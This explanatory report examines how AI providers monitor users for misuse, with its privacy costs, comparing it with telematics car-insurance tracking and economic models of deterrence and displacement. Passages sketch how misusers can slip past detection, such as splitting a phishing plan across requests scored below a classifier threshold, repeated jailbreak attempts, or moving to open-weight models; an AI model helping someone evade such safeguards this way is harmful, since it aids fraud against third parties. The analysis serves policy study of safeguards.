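# Monitoring AI users to detect misuse, and its privacy costs

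## How AI providers monitor users, and why drivers are a useful comparison

Usage monitoring means scanning and storing customers' exchanges with an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and having people review them, to find misuse. The company that runs the model, called the provider, does the monitoring. Misuse is any use that breaks the provider's rules and could harm other people, such as fraud, cyberattacks, weapons work or threats of violence. The customer's text is called a prompt, and the model's reply is called an output. Some customers type prompts into an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Others are businesses whose software sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), often on behalf of thousands of people the provider never deals with.

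The idea of monitoring AI users for misuse predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed that cloud companies look for suspicious patterns in how customers use rented AI tools. Their main example was facial recognition. A customer who sends requests at a very high rate, or searches for the same face across many unrelated pictures, might be watching a population or tracking one person. But a photo-storage firm would also send many faces, and the researchers stressed that such patterns usually only indicate possible misuse. They also pointed out that providers already record each transaction for billing, and that some customers might not accept being watched.

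Monitoring is one of several safeguards against misuse. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that if one safeguard fails, another may still prevent the harm. But monitoring has drawbacks that refusals do not. It exposes lawful customers' private material to software and occasionally to strangers, and it may push misusers towards other tools without stopping them. Its benefits are also hard to measure, because a provider can count the accounts it bans but not the frauds it prevents. This is the main reason to compare AI users with drivers, since insurers have tracked drivers for decades and accidents leave records.

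### From a request to a ban

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, publishes the clearest account of the sequence. The first step is a classifier, a program (often a language model itself) that sorts text or images into categories. Microsoft's classifiers check prompts and outputs for several kinds of harm and assign a severity level. Anthropic runs many classifiers at once during a conversation, each for a particular kind of harm. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that if a user seems to be producing spam or malware, the company can give the model extra instructions to steer its reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also describes blocklists, user reports, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

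The provider then combines results across an account and over time. Microsoft's system takes into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) count as a sign of intent. Microsoft also offers businesses that build on its models a dashboard that shows an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each of their users and how that score changed over a chosen period. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an automated propaganda operation even if no single post looks like a violation.

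Combining scores is a problem when one account covers many people. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for the whole account, so a few bad users can trigger a warning for a business that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic suggests that businesses assign an ID to each user. Sharing these IDs with Anthropic is optional, but it lets the company pinpoint violations more precisely. It also lets the company follow individual users whose activity it could previously see only as part of the account's combined activity.

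By default, OpenAI generates monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. A business needs OpenAI's approval to have its content left out, for instance through zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. For consumers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the company removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, but keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A false positive, meaning lawful use wrongly flagged as misuse, can therefore leave a private conversation on the company's systems for two years.

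A person may then read the material, though often nobody does. Microsoft runs a second automated check by default and brings in an employee if that check is inconclusive or unavailable. According to Microsoft, reviewers can open only prompts and outputs that the system has already flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval for each access request. OpenAI relies more openly on people. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. For example, a novelist and a poisoner can ask very similar questions about poison. A fairer review is often more intrusive, because the context that clears the novelist includes more of their private writing.

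Finally, the provider acts. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending or ending their access. Anthropic warns users, bans some of them and takes appeals. OpenAI may disable an account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Most cases stay between the company and the user, but OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

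### Why some misuse shows only across many requests

In February 2026 OpenAI described a small set of accounts, probably from China, that had asked its models about people in the United States, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and had sought guidance on face-swapping software (Insurance Journal, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). A reporter, a job applicant or a film student might ask any one of those things, but the combination looks suspicious. Even then, the provider may see only part of a scheme. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes that several accounts in OpenAI's report used the chatbot alongside other tools, including social media accounts, while posing as a dating agency, law firms or US officials.

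A provider may need to store requests to detect misuse that is spread across several of them. Suppose it flags any request that its classifier scores above 0.8 out of 1. Over four days, a customer asks for the names of people who work in a hospital's payroll office (0.1), a friendly email reminding staff to renew their passwords (0.2), a web page that resembles the hospital's log-in page (0.5), and a way to save whatever visitors type there (0.4). No request reaches the threshold. Anyone who reads all four together will suspect a plan to steal passwords, or possibly a security drill, and will at least want to ask. If the provider deletes each request after answering it, nobody can read them together. Keeping only the scores would not help much, because many harmless customers have the same scores.

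Simple repetition is easier to catch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which since June 2026 has required 30 days of data storage for many business customers of its most capable models, gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A running count might expose that without much stored text. People who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, both listed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), are harder to catch. OpenAI acknowledges there that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction individually. Microsoft similarly warns that detection may be less accurate for customers it exempts from human review, but doesn't say how much less.

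How long a provider needs to store data depends on how slowly the misuse unfolds. Thirty days of storage would easily cover the invented hospital case but would miss much of a six-month scheme. Storing data for longer would catch more slow schemes, but the provider would also keep every lawful customer's text for longer, and nearly all the stored text would be lawful.

### Telematics insurance

Telematics devices and phone apps record how a person drives a vehicle and send the data to an insurer, employer or manufacturer. NAIC's *Telematics*, a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators, dates the first American insurance programmes to the late 1990s. The devices can record distance, time of day, location, fast acceleration, hard braking and hard cornering. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* describes how that large insurer uses such records to set prices. Progressive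 counts hard brakes, defined as losing about seven miles per hour or more within one second, as well as fast starts, total minutes of driving, minutes between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends and, for many app users, time spent holding a phone. Under its newest terms, it records for as long as the policy runs and, after each policy period of six or 12 months, lowers the price for safer habits or raises it for riskier ones. Insurers typically offer 10 or 15 percent off just for signing up, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to NAIC Property and Casualty Committee on Telematics* (2025) notes that some insurers never raise the price for bad scores.

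Monitoring drivers is fairly similar to monitoring AI users. In both cases a company watches conduct it could not otherwise see, scores it automatically, adds up the scores over weeks or months and attaches consequences to the total. The signals are also imperfect in the same way. The recorded change in speed is the same whether a driver brakes hard out of inattention or because a child ran into the road.

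### Deterrence, displacement and selection

Monitoring can have three effects that reduce the bad conduct a company sees, but only one of them clearly makes other people safer.

Deterrence means people give up harmful conduct because they expect someone to detect it. A driver who knows that the app counts hard brakes leaves more distance from the car in front. A man thinking of using a chatbot to write fake messages from a bank drops the idea because the account is in his name and he expects the provider to notice.

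Displacement means that harmful conduct moves to another place, tool or form. Progressive lets customers who use its plug-in device choose which of their cars to enrol, so a household could enrol the family car and drive the other one at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The household's score would improve without the road becoming any safer. In the AI case, a fraudster whose account the provider has banned can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own machine, and use it without its maker seeing. Splitting a suspicious job across several accounts with the same provider is also displacement.

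Selection is a change in who the customers are, rather than in how they behave. If careful drivers sign up for tracking and reckless ones stay away, the tracked group will have fewer accidents even if nobody drives any differently. With AI, the customers who leave may be the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data storage. If a bank switches to another provider for this reason, its departure does not reduce fraud among the customers who remain.

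Displacement and selection can overlap. If a fraudster leaves for another model and continues the fraud there, the harm has moved (displacement) and the original provider is left with a different mix of customers (selection).

Suppose a provider finds 100 apparent fraud attempts in one month and 60 in the month after it announces stricter monitoring. Of the missing 40, perhaps people gave up on ten and moved 25 to other tools. The last five might have been false alarms set off by a bank's anti-fraud team, which has since switched to a provider that stores nothing. Apparent attempts would have fallen by 40 percent, but only ten frauds would have been prevented. The provider could not tell from its own records whether it had prevented ten or all 40.

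### Where drivers and AI users differ

Tracked drivers usually volunteer, and insurers pay them to take part. AI providers monitor most users by default and don't pay them for it, and where exemptions exist, businesses have to apply for them. Findings about drivers may therefore not apply to AI users. Drivers who agree to tracking may be more careful, or keener to improve, than drivers in general. When tracked drivers do improve, the payment may be more of a cause than the monitoring, and AI providers mostly penalise bad behaviour without rewarding good behaviour.

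Evidence from drivers probably overstates how far monitoring deters the worst AI misuse, because serious misuse is deliberate and bad driving is mostly careless. Few people gain anything from braking late, so a small discount or a phone reminder might be enough to change the habit. A fraudster gains income, expects countermeasures and will work to get around them. Evidence from drivers may be a better guide to casual misuse, such as when an angry person asks for help with a threatening message and would be embarrassed to learn that someone might read it.

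Drivers and AI users also differ in how easily they can leave, and this is probably the largest difference on this list. A driver can quit the tracking programme, with some disadvantage, but still has to get to work on the same roads. An AI user can change models in minutes and, as Bengio and colleagues note, can escape the original developer's oversight entirely by using an open-weight model. Displacement is therefore likely to be smaller among drivers than among AI users. If the other model is weaker or harder to set up, moving may still hinder a misuser, and displacement would then remove part of the harm.

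Progressive cannot intervene while a customer is driving, and it mainly responds to risky driving by changing the price at the next renewal, which may be months away. An AI provider can cut off a reply in the middle of a conversation or close the account the same day. Monitoring AI users could therefore prevent some harm without deterring anybody, and studies of drivers will not measure that part of the benefit.

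Driving data and AI prompts are different kinds of records. Insurers can check driving scores against accident claims, but AI providers seldom learn what a customer did with an output. They have to count flags and bans instead, which rise when either misuse increases or detection improves. A location history can be very revealing, but prompts may contain a medical worry, a client's secrets or an unfinished argument in the user's own words. While drivers who dislike being tracked can brake more gently and lose nothing, AI users may respond to monitoring by not asking their question.

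## Economic theory of deterrence, displacement and customer loss

Most economic work on deterrence builds on *Crime and Punishment*, an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974) assumed that people offend when they would gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time, and he set aside special theories of the criminal mind. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

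### Becker's model

Suppose an offence brings a gain Y, which can include satisfaction as well as money. With probability p, the authorities convict the offender and impose a penalty equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility, meaning the value of this gamble to that person, is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − p × f, the gain minus the probability of conviction times the penalty. A fraud worth $1,000 is a bad bet if it carries a 40 percent chance of a $3,000 penalty, because the expected penalty is $1,200.

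Raising either the probability of conviction (p) or the severity of punishment (f) should therefore reduce crime. People with experience of the courts tend to think that p matters more. Becker showed that in the model this is true only if offenders like taking risks. He also cited studies of seven American felonies in which p usually had the larger effect.

Raising p, the probability of catching an offender, is expensive because it takes more police and courts, while a bigger fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very heavily. An AI provider can't do this because, apart from going to the police, the worst it can usually do to a customer is close the account. It therefore has to rely mainly on p, which it raises by scanning more text, storing it for longer and having more people read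 it. Lawful customers bear much of that burden. Becker also argued that beyond some point, extra enforcement does society more harm than good. Lost privacy is one reason why that point might come fairly early for usage monitoring.

In Becker's model, the number of offences also depends on the income a person could earn from lawful work and from other crimes. *Positive Incentives* (MacLeod and Rivera, 2024) extends the model and points to growing evidence that income support and job subsidies can reduce crime. AI providers have little influence over a fraudster's job prospects or the other tools a fraudster could use.

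### Why a ban can be a weak penalty

If the penalty is a ban, f depends on what the person can do afterwards. Suppose a translator who uses a chatbot for lawful work is tempted to use it once for a fraud worth $1,000 (all the figures are invented). The provider has a 40 percent chance of noticing, but only after the money has arrived. If no other model could do the translations, losing the account might cost the translator $3,000. The expected penalty would then be $1,200, and the fraud would not be worth it. If a rival model translates nearly as well, the ban might cost only $300 in lost quality and wasted time. The expected penalty is then $120, and the fraud pays. More monitoring wouldn't change this, because even if the translator were certain to lose the account, the $1,000 gain would exceed the $300 loss.

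Banning a user from one AI model is a weak deterrent if they can switch to a similar one. Economists have made the same point about firing workers. In the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), a worker who could immediately find an equally good job would have no reason to fear dismissal, so some unemployment is needed to keep workers from shirking. Schlicht (1985) wrote in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device* that dismissal "must bite" to be an effective threat.

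Someone who opened an account only to commit fraud has even less to lose than the translator. A ban ends their fraud on that service, but apart from the trouble of setting up the account, it leaves them no worse off than if they had never tried, so they have little reason to stop before the provider notices. The threat of a ban should therefore work best on people who also have a valuable lawful use for their account, and they are probably not the people providers worry about most.

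A ban deters even less if the person can open another account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where people could easily take new identities and so misbehave without damaging their reputations. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned some trust, but honest newcomers must accept this too. An AI provider's equivalent might be identity checks or low usage limits on new accounts. These would make a ban a greater setback for a fraudster but would somewhat inconvenience everyone who signs up.

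A ban can still prevent harm if it comes before the fraud is complete, because the fraudster then loses the gain as well as the account.

### Counting the harm that moves elsewhere

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five things offenders can change in response to prevention: the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Displacement can still leave the public better off. In the guide's example, crimes fall by 100 in one area and rise by 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. The guide calls displacement "benign" if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones and "malign" if they make matters worse.

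The same accounting works for AI misuse. Start with all the attempts that people would make on a provider's service if it did no monitoring, and assume for now that each would do the same amount of harm. Once monitoring begins, people abandon a share d of the attempts. They take a share s to another tool, where each attempt does a fraction r of its original harm. The provider stops a share k of the attempts that remain. As a proportion of the original harm, total harm falls by

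d + s(1 − r) + (1 − d − s)k

Suppose, for illustration, that d = 0.2, s = 0.5, r = 0.8 and k = 0.4. Out of 100 attempts, people abandon 20 and move 50 elsewhere. The 50 that move do 80 percent of their original harm, which reduces total harm by the equivalent of ten attempts. The provider stops 12 of the remaining 30. Total harm falls by 20 + 10 + 12, or 42 percent. But only 18 attempts succeed on the provider's own service, so the provider sees misuse fall by 82 percent. The gap of 40 points is s × r, the harm now done elsewhere, which the provider does not see.

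Changing r alone shows how much depends on the substitute.

| Harm done by a moved attempt, relative to the original (r) | Fall in total harm | Fall the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the substitute is useless) | 82% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 82% |
| 1 (the substitute is just as good) | 32% | 82% |
| 1.5 (the substitute is more harmful) | 7% | 82% |

If r were above 1.64, monitoring would increase total harm, but the provider would still see the same 82 percent improvement. An r above 1 is possible if, for example, the misuser moves from a model that refuses some requests to one that refuses nothing. The obvious substitutes are open-weight models, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes as close to the best closed models, though with substantial switching costs.

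The formula also implies that driving a misuser to another service can be worse for the public than keeping them and trying to catch them. With these numbers, an attempt that stays on the service does 60 percent of its original harm on average, because the provider stops 40 percent of such attempts, while an attempt that moves does 80 percent. The same holds whenever r is greater than 1 − k. If the provider monitored in secret, so that nobody gave up or left, and still stopped 40 percent of attempts, total harm would fall by 40 percent. That is nearly as good as the 42 percent from monitoring openly, although the provider's own figures would show only about half the reduction. A large drop in visible misuse after an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the announcement did any good. This isn't a good case for secret monitoring, which would deny lawful customers any choice about being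 monitored.

Attempts differ in how much harm they would do, and the people behind the worst ones may be the most willing to move. If each of the 50 attempts that move would have done three times as much harm as each of the others, and everything else is unchanged, total harm falls by only 31 percent. The provider still counts 82 percent fewer successful attempts.

The four shares also affect one another. If the provider gets better at catching people (a higher k), more of them will probably give up or leave (a higher d or s). Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, modelled the choice between giving up and going elsewhere for theft and robbery. They found that visible precautions are more likely to divert criminals than to deter them when the property is more valuable or other victims are easier to find. By the same reasoning, s should be large for lucrative fraud and small for someone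 who wants help with a nasty message and won't bother to install another model.

The formula might also understate the benefits of monitoring. Crime prevention schemes sometimes reduce crime in places they don't cover, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls a diffusion of benefits. People planning to misuse other chatbots might hear about one provider's bans, assume every provider is watching, and drop their plans.

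### Who accepts voluntary monitoring

Monitoring can also change who the customers are. If people can choose whether a company monitors them, those who refuse may look as though they have something to hide. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this kind of inference using a model of a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer. The salesman can withhold facts but can't lie. A sensible buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

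Economists call this process unravelling. For example, a car insurer might have four drivers who cost it $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year in claims. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, $700. It then offers tracking, and charges tracked drivers exactly what they cost. The $400 and $600 drivers sign up because they save money. The other two cost $900 on average, so the insurer raises the untracked price to $900, and the $800 driver signs up too. Only the $1,000 driver is left, and refusing tracking now reveals that driver's high cost. Tracking was voluntary throughout, but three of the four drivers would have paid more if they had refused it.

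Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, warned that the same pressure could lead people to give up personal information much more widely, in a "full-disclosure future". Milgrom's result depends on strong assumptions, however. Disclosure must involve no expense or other burden, and the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. If people dislike disclosure for its own sake, the process can stop early. Suppose the $400 driver hates tracking and would pay $500 a year to avoid it, while the others don't mind. The $600 driver signs up. The remaining three cost $733 on average, which is less than the $800 driver would pay with tracking, so nobody else joins. By staying out, the $400 driver has kept the untracked price low enough for the two riskier drivers to stay untracked as well.

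The insurer can then infer little from a refusal. *Transparency Aversion and Insurance Market Equilibria* (Gemmo, Browne and Gründl, 2017) models a market in which some low-risk customers refuse monitoring because they value their privacy. If high-risk customers are numerous enough, offering a monitored policy can make some customers better off and nobody worse off. But where low-risk customers had been subsidising high-risk ones, the monitored policy shrinks or ends the subsidy, leaving customers who reveal their information better off and those who keep it private worse off. In the four-driver example, the privacy-minded driver pays $733 instead of $700 because another driver agreed to tracking.

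How far unravelling goes in practice depends on who dislikes disclosure and how much. In an experiment reported in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015), people playing workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. Unravelling was common, but less so than theory predicts, and people revealed less when the experimenters described the information as health information. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) estimates real drivers' average dislike of monitoring at $93, enough to help prevent unravelling.

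For much the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat a customer's request for zero data retention as a sign of bad intent. Fraudsters have reason to ask for it, but so do law firms, which have a duty of confidentiality and probably far outnumber them.

### Who leaves when monitoring is compulsory

If monitoring is compulsory, customers who dislike it can avoid it only by leaving. The mix of customers who stay depends on whether misusers or lawful customers with secrets dislike it more.

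A provider might have 1,000 customers, ten of whom (1 percent) are misusers. If monitoring mostly bothers misusers, perhaps five of them leave along with ten lawful customers. Misusers then make up about 0.5 percent of those who remain. If monitoring mostly bothers banks, hospitals and lawyers, perhaps 200 lawful customers leave along with one misuser. Misusers then make up about 1.1 percent, and a provider that looked only at this rate might think monitoring had encouraged misuse.

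If the five misusers carry on as before with another model, r is 1 and their departure has prevented no harm, even though the rate has halved. The formula for total harm also omits the loss to the 200 lawful customers who left, who now have to use a model they like less or do without one.

### What competitors do

How many customers a company loses by monitoring them depends heavily on whether its rivals monitor too. *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) analysed a market with two car insurers. Tracking helps an insurer with adverse selection, which arises when it can't tell risky customers from safe ones, and with moral hazard, where people take less care because they don't bear the full cost of the harm or nobody is observing them.

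Chen and Jiang found that when one insurer adopts tracking, a second may have no reason to copy it, even if the technology is free. Finder (2019), in *Study analyzes benefits of tracking devices for auto insurance*, quotes Jiang's explanation that the insurer with tracking can pursue low-risk drivers while other companies target high-risk ones. The two insurers then compete less for the same drivers, so both can earn more, and drivers as a group get a worse deal.

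AI companies could divide their market in a similar way, with one provider monitoring users closely and another selling privacy. But an insurer pays for risky drivers' accidents, so it has to charge those drivers more. An AI provider that takes on another company's fraudsters collects the same fees from them as from anyone else, while their victims bear most of the losses. Unless it faces legal liability or a threat to its reputation, the provider has less reason than an insurer to care who its new customers are.

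In Hui-Wen and Png's model of theft, by contrast, when one potential victim adds security, the others also spend more because they would suffer the diverted thefts. AI providers might respond the same way to misuse that hurts them directly, such as customers paying with stolen cards. For fraud against third parties, Chen and Jiang's divided market seems more likely.

The two researchers' own choices also show why refusing tracking is a poor indicator of risk. Chen accepted it and saved $113.73, while Jiang refused it because of privacy concerns. Their study was theoretical. Jiang told Finder that they lacked the data to check what had happened to prices and customers, but that the insurers had it.

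## Insurance records of tracked drivers

Insurers did have the data, as Jiang said. The economists Jin and Vasserman obtained files on more than a million drivers in 22 states, covering 2012 to 2016, from one large US insurer. The insurer, which they do not name, ran the country's first major tracking programme. Its files recorded who had accepted tracking, each tracked driver's score, and the number of claims every driver made. Because people claim for accidents whether or not there is a device in the car, Jin and Vasserman could measure the harm drivers did both with and without tracking.

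### How the programme worked

The insurer offered tracking only to new customers. Those who accepted received a small device by post, plugged it into the car and had until the end of the fifth month to record 100 to 150 days of driving. The company told them it would look at mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, but did not tell them how it turned these into a discount. The device beeped when they drove badly, and they could look up their trips online.

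Drivers who signed up got an average of 4.6 percent off their first six months. At the first renewal, the insurer adjusted the price based on the driver's score, typically with a discount of about 7 percent that carried over into later renewals. It rarely charged a tracked driver extra. Customers who refused tracking paid the ordinary price.

Even so, most new customers refused, and only about 10 to 20 percent completed the programme, depending on the state and the date. Of those who started, 27 percent dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period when the insurer told them what discount to expect and they could leave without a penalty. Jin and Vasserman count these drop-outs as untracked, reasoning that they changed their minds once they knew their likely result.

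The study covers only policies with one driver and one car, so it is fairly safe to assume that the customer was driving. It also covers only liability claims, for accidents in which the customer was at least partly at fault and someone else suffered a loss. These accidents are harder to leave unreported than hitting a gatepost, because an injured person will usually want compensation. The average driver made such a claim only about once every ten years, so measuring a change in behaviour takes hundreds of thousands of drivers.

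### The same drivers with and without the device

Jin and Vasserman used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the volunteers' claims changed after tracking ended, and subtracted the change among untracked drivers over the same period. Comparing the volunteers with themselves avoids mistaking existing differences between volunteers and other drivers for an effect of tracking. The subtraction is meant to account for other reasons that accident rates change over time.

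Before statistical adjustment, the volunteers made about 32 claims per 1,000 drivers in the six months with the device, and about 39 per 1,000 in each six-month period afterwards. The rate for untracked drivers fell from about 45 to about 44, so the difference between the two groups' changes was eight. After adjusting for everything the insurer used to set prices, such as age, car and past accidents, Jin and Vasserman put the difference at nine. On that estimate, claims were 23 percent lower during tracking than after it. The volunteers who finished on time had the device in the car for an average of 142 days, so a fully tracked six months would have meant about 30 percent fewer claims.

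The researchers had no claims records from before people joined the insurer, so they measured the effect of tracking by how claims changed when it stopped. Their method assumes that without the device the two groups' claims would have moved in parallel. In later periods, when nobody had a device, they found no sign that the groups' claims were diverging. Volunteers might drive unusually carefully in their first months with a new insurer for some other reason, but it is hard to think of one that would end at the same time as the tracking. People might also have removed the device after a crash, but of more than 10,000 claims by monitored customers, only 13 came within a week of someone dropping out.

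In the first six months, the volunteers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than untracked drivers with the same recorded characteristics. Changed behaviour accounts for nine of the 14, or 64 percent, and selection for the other five, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up. Crediting the whole gap to tracking would have overstated its effect by more than half, even though the company already knew each customer's age, address, credit history and driving record. An AI provider that compares monitored accounts with exempt ones usually knows much less about its customers, so its estimate could be further off.

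Jin and Vasserman note that the 30 percent figure applies to volunteers. They suspect that people who refused tracking would have found it harder to change, in which case tracking everyone would have a smaller average effect. The main estimate also excludes anyone who left the insurer within 18 months. Jin and Vasserman can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that somebody was watching, since every tracked driver had both.

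### Which habits changed

Claims data cannot show how people changed their driving. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses daily driving records from another programme, run by a major US insurer. About 30 percent of some 135,000 new customers in 15 states signed up between 2012 and 2014. Drivers could keep the device in for up to 26 weeks, and the insurer never raised anyone's price because of what it recorded. The average permanent discount was 12 percent.

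Over six months, drivers reduced their hard braking by an average of 21 percent, with most of the improvement in the first six weeks. Their overall score rose by 9 percent and levelled off after about 11 weeks. They did not drive less, and by the end drivers under 35 were driving almost a mile a day more. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that it is easier to brake gently than to find another way to get to work. It seems reasonable to expect something similar of AI users, who might readily give up rude or reckless requests but not requests they depend on for income.

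Average hard braking fell from 5.5 times a day in the first week to fewer than three in the last, a much larger drop than 21 percent. Some of that fall may have come from heavy brakers removing the device around weeks 11 and 12, when the insurer told everyone their updated discount. The 21 percent figure instead compares drivers with themselves. It could still be too low, because the records begin in each driver's first week with the device, when some were probably already driving more carefully. The researchers also had no braking records for untracked customers, so they couldn't rule out that new customers' driving would have improved a little without tracking.

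Differences between states give some evidence on whether the money mattered. Four of the 15 states had no-fault insurance, under which each insurer pays for its own customers' losses regardless of who caused the accident. Premiums there averaged $131 a month, against $102 elsewhere, so a percentage discount was worth more. Scores rose by 5.7 points in the no-fault states and 4.6 in the others. Bigger savings therefore seem to have produced better driving, though the two groups of states may differ in many ways besides their insurance law. The improvement among drivers with less at stake is more striking. Either small sums are enough, or the beeping and the feeling of being watched account for much of the improvement.

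### Whether the roads became safer

An insurer's claims data cover only its own customers, so they can miss bad driving that has moved elsewhere. Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, avoided this problem by counting all the vehicles in fatal accidents in each state from 1994 to 2014. Swapping drivers or cars does not change that count, which is about as close as the research on driving gets to measuring the total harm in the formula for displacement.

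Tracking programmes reached different states at different times. Progressive launched in six states in 2008 and was in 43 by 2012, and four other insurers followed. Reimers and Shiller compared states as the programmes arrived and estimated that each additional insurer offering tracking reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6 percent. Because local changes such as better road lighting could also reduce deaths, they looked separately at accidents outside a car's home state, which those changes would not affect. This test also pointed to a reduction in the first few years after launch.

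The implied effect on each enrolled driver is very large. By 2014 the average state had 2.88 programmes, which would mean a fall of about 4.6 percent in vehicles in fatal accidents. Surveys suggested that 9 percent of drivers had enrolled, so those drivers would have had to cut their risk of a fatal accident by about half. That is much more than the 30 percent improvement in Jin and Vasserman's study. Many enrolled drivers also no longer had a device in the car, because some programmes tracked people for as little as 30 days and then left the discount in place.

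Jin and Vasserman give two further reasons for doubt. They cite an industry estimate that tracking covered under 4 percent of the market in 2014. If that is right, fatal accidents fell by more than the tracked drivers' share of the market, which is possible only if their caution also kept many other vehicles out of fatal accidents. They also compared their insurer's records with the launch dates in the published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), and found that the dates were up to four years too early. They attribute most of the discrepancy to trials the insurer ran before the full launch.

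The timing of the reduction is also a little odd. Reimers and Shiller found that it was largest in the first few years and small and statistically insignificant after three. They infer that drivers make an effort while an insurer tracks them and then relax, which fits the rise in claims after the device was removed. But many new customers were still signing up, so the effect should have lasted longer. One survey cited by Soleymanian and colleagues found that the share of US consumers with a tracked policy nearly doubled between early 2013 and mid-2014. Tracking probably did prevent some deaths, but the estimate of how many is weak.

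### What a score says about a driver

Tracking scores predicted accidents well. In the six months after tracking ended, the fifth of Jin and Vasserman's volunteers with the best scores had claims 60 percent below the average for untracked drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores had claims 40 percent above it. Past claims predict accidents poorly by comparison, because most dangerous drivers get through any given six months without an accident.

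Most drivers with bad scores still don't have accidents. If the average driver makes 0.05 liability claims in six months, one whose risk is 40 percent higher makes 0.07, so more than nine in ten of the worst-scoring drivers would make no such claim in the next six months. This is acceptable to an insurer because a bad score only changes the price. Cancelling all their policies would be much harder to justify, and an AI provider does roughly that when it bans accounts based on a risk score.

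A driving score also reflects how people drive when they know someone is recording them. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a year-long randomised experiment on this, run by an insurer and a large Asian car rental firm. People drove less harshly when the device was on, and the riskier drivers changed the most. Tracking therefore made safer and riskier drivers look more alike than they were.

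Suppose a cautious driver normally brakes harshly twice in 100 miles and a reckless one ten times (the figures are invented). With a tracking device on, the cautious driver's count falls to 1.8 and the reckless driver's to four. An insurer that knows people drive better when tracked might scale both figures up by 50 percent. Its estimate would then be slightly too high for the cautious driver, at 2.7, and much too low for the reckless one, at six. According to *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, ignoring the fact that tracking changes some drivers' behaviour more than others' can more than double the share of drivers that an insurer puts in the wrong category. The insurer might then do better with traditional customer profiles and no tracking. The researchers recommend a pilot study to measure how the effect varies with a driver's normal behaviour.

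These results cast some doubt on Jin and Vasserman's guess that tracking would have less effect on the people who refused it. Those people were riskier on average, and in the rental experiment the riskier drivers improved the most. Jin and Vasserman found no clear pattern in how the effect varied between types of customer, but they could only compare characteristics the insurer had on file. So it is uncertain whether compulsory tracking would have more or less effect per driver than voluntary tracking.

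Lee and colleagues also found that most drivers kept some of their better habits after tracking ended, while a few drove more dangerously. They attribute the more dangerous driving to crowding out, in which an outside incentive displaces a person's own reasons for taking care. Lasting improvement is less evident in the American claims data. Jin and Vasserman used old speeding records to test whether tracking had taught people to drive better, and couldn't detect any learning.

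### Why most drivers refused

Far more drivers would have accepted tracking if they had considered only the money. Jin and Vasserman calculated what each driver stood to gain, then estimated how much drivers must have disliked tracking, in dollars, for so few to sign up. The average was $93, and for half of all drivers it was between $80 and $105. The average liability premium was $380 for six months, so discounts of 4.6 percent in the first period and 7 percent in the second would save roughly $44 in the first year, which was too little to outweigh a typical driver's dislike of tracking.

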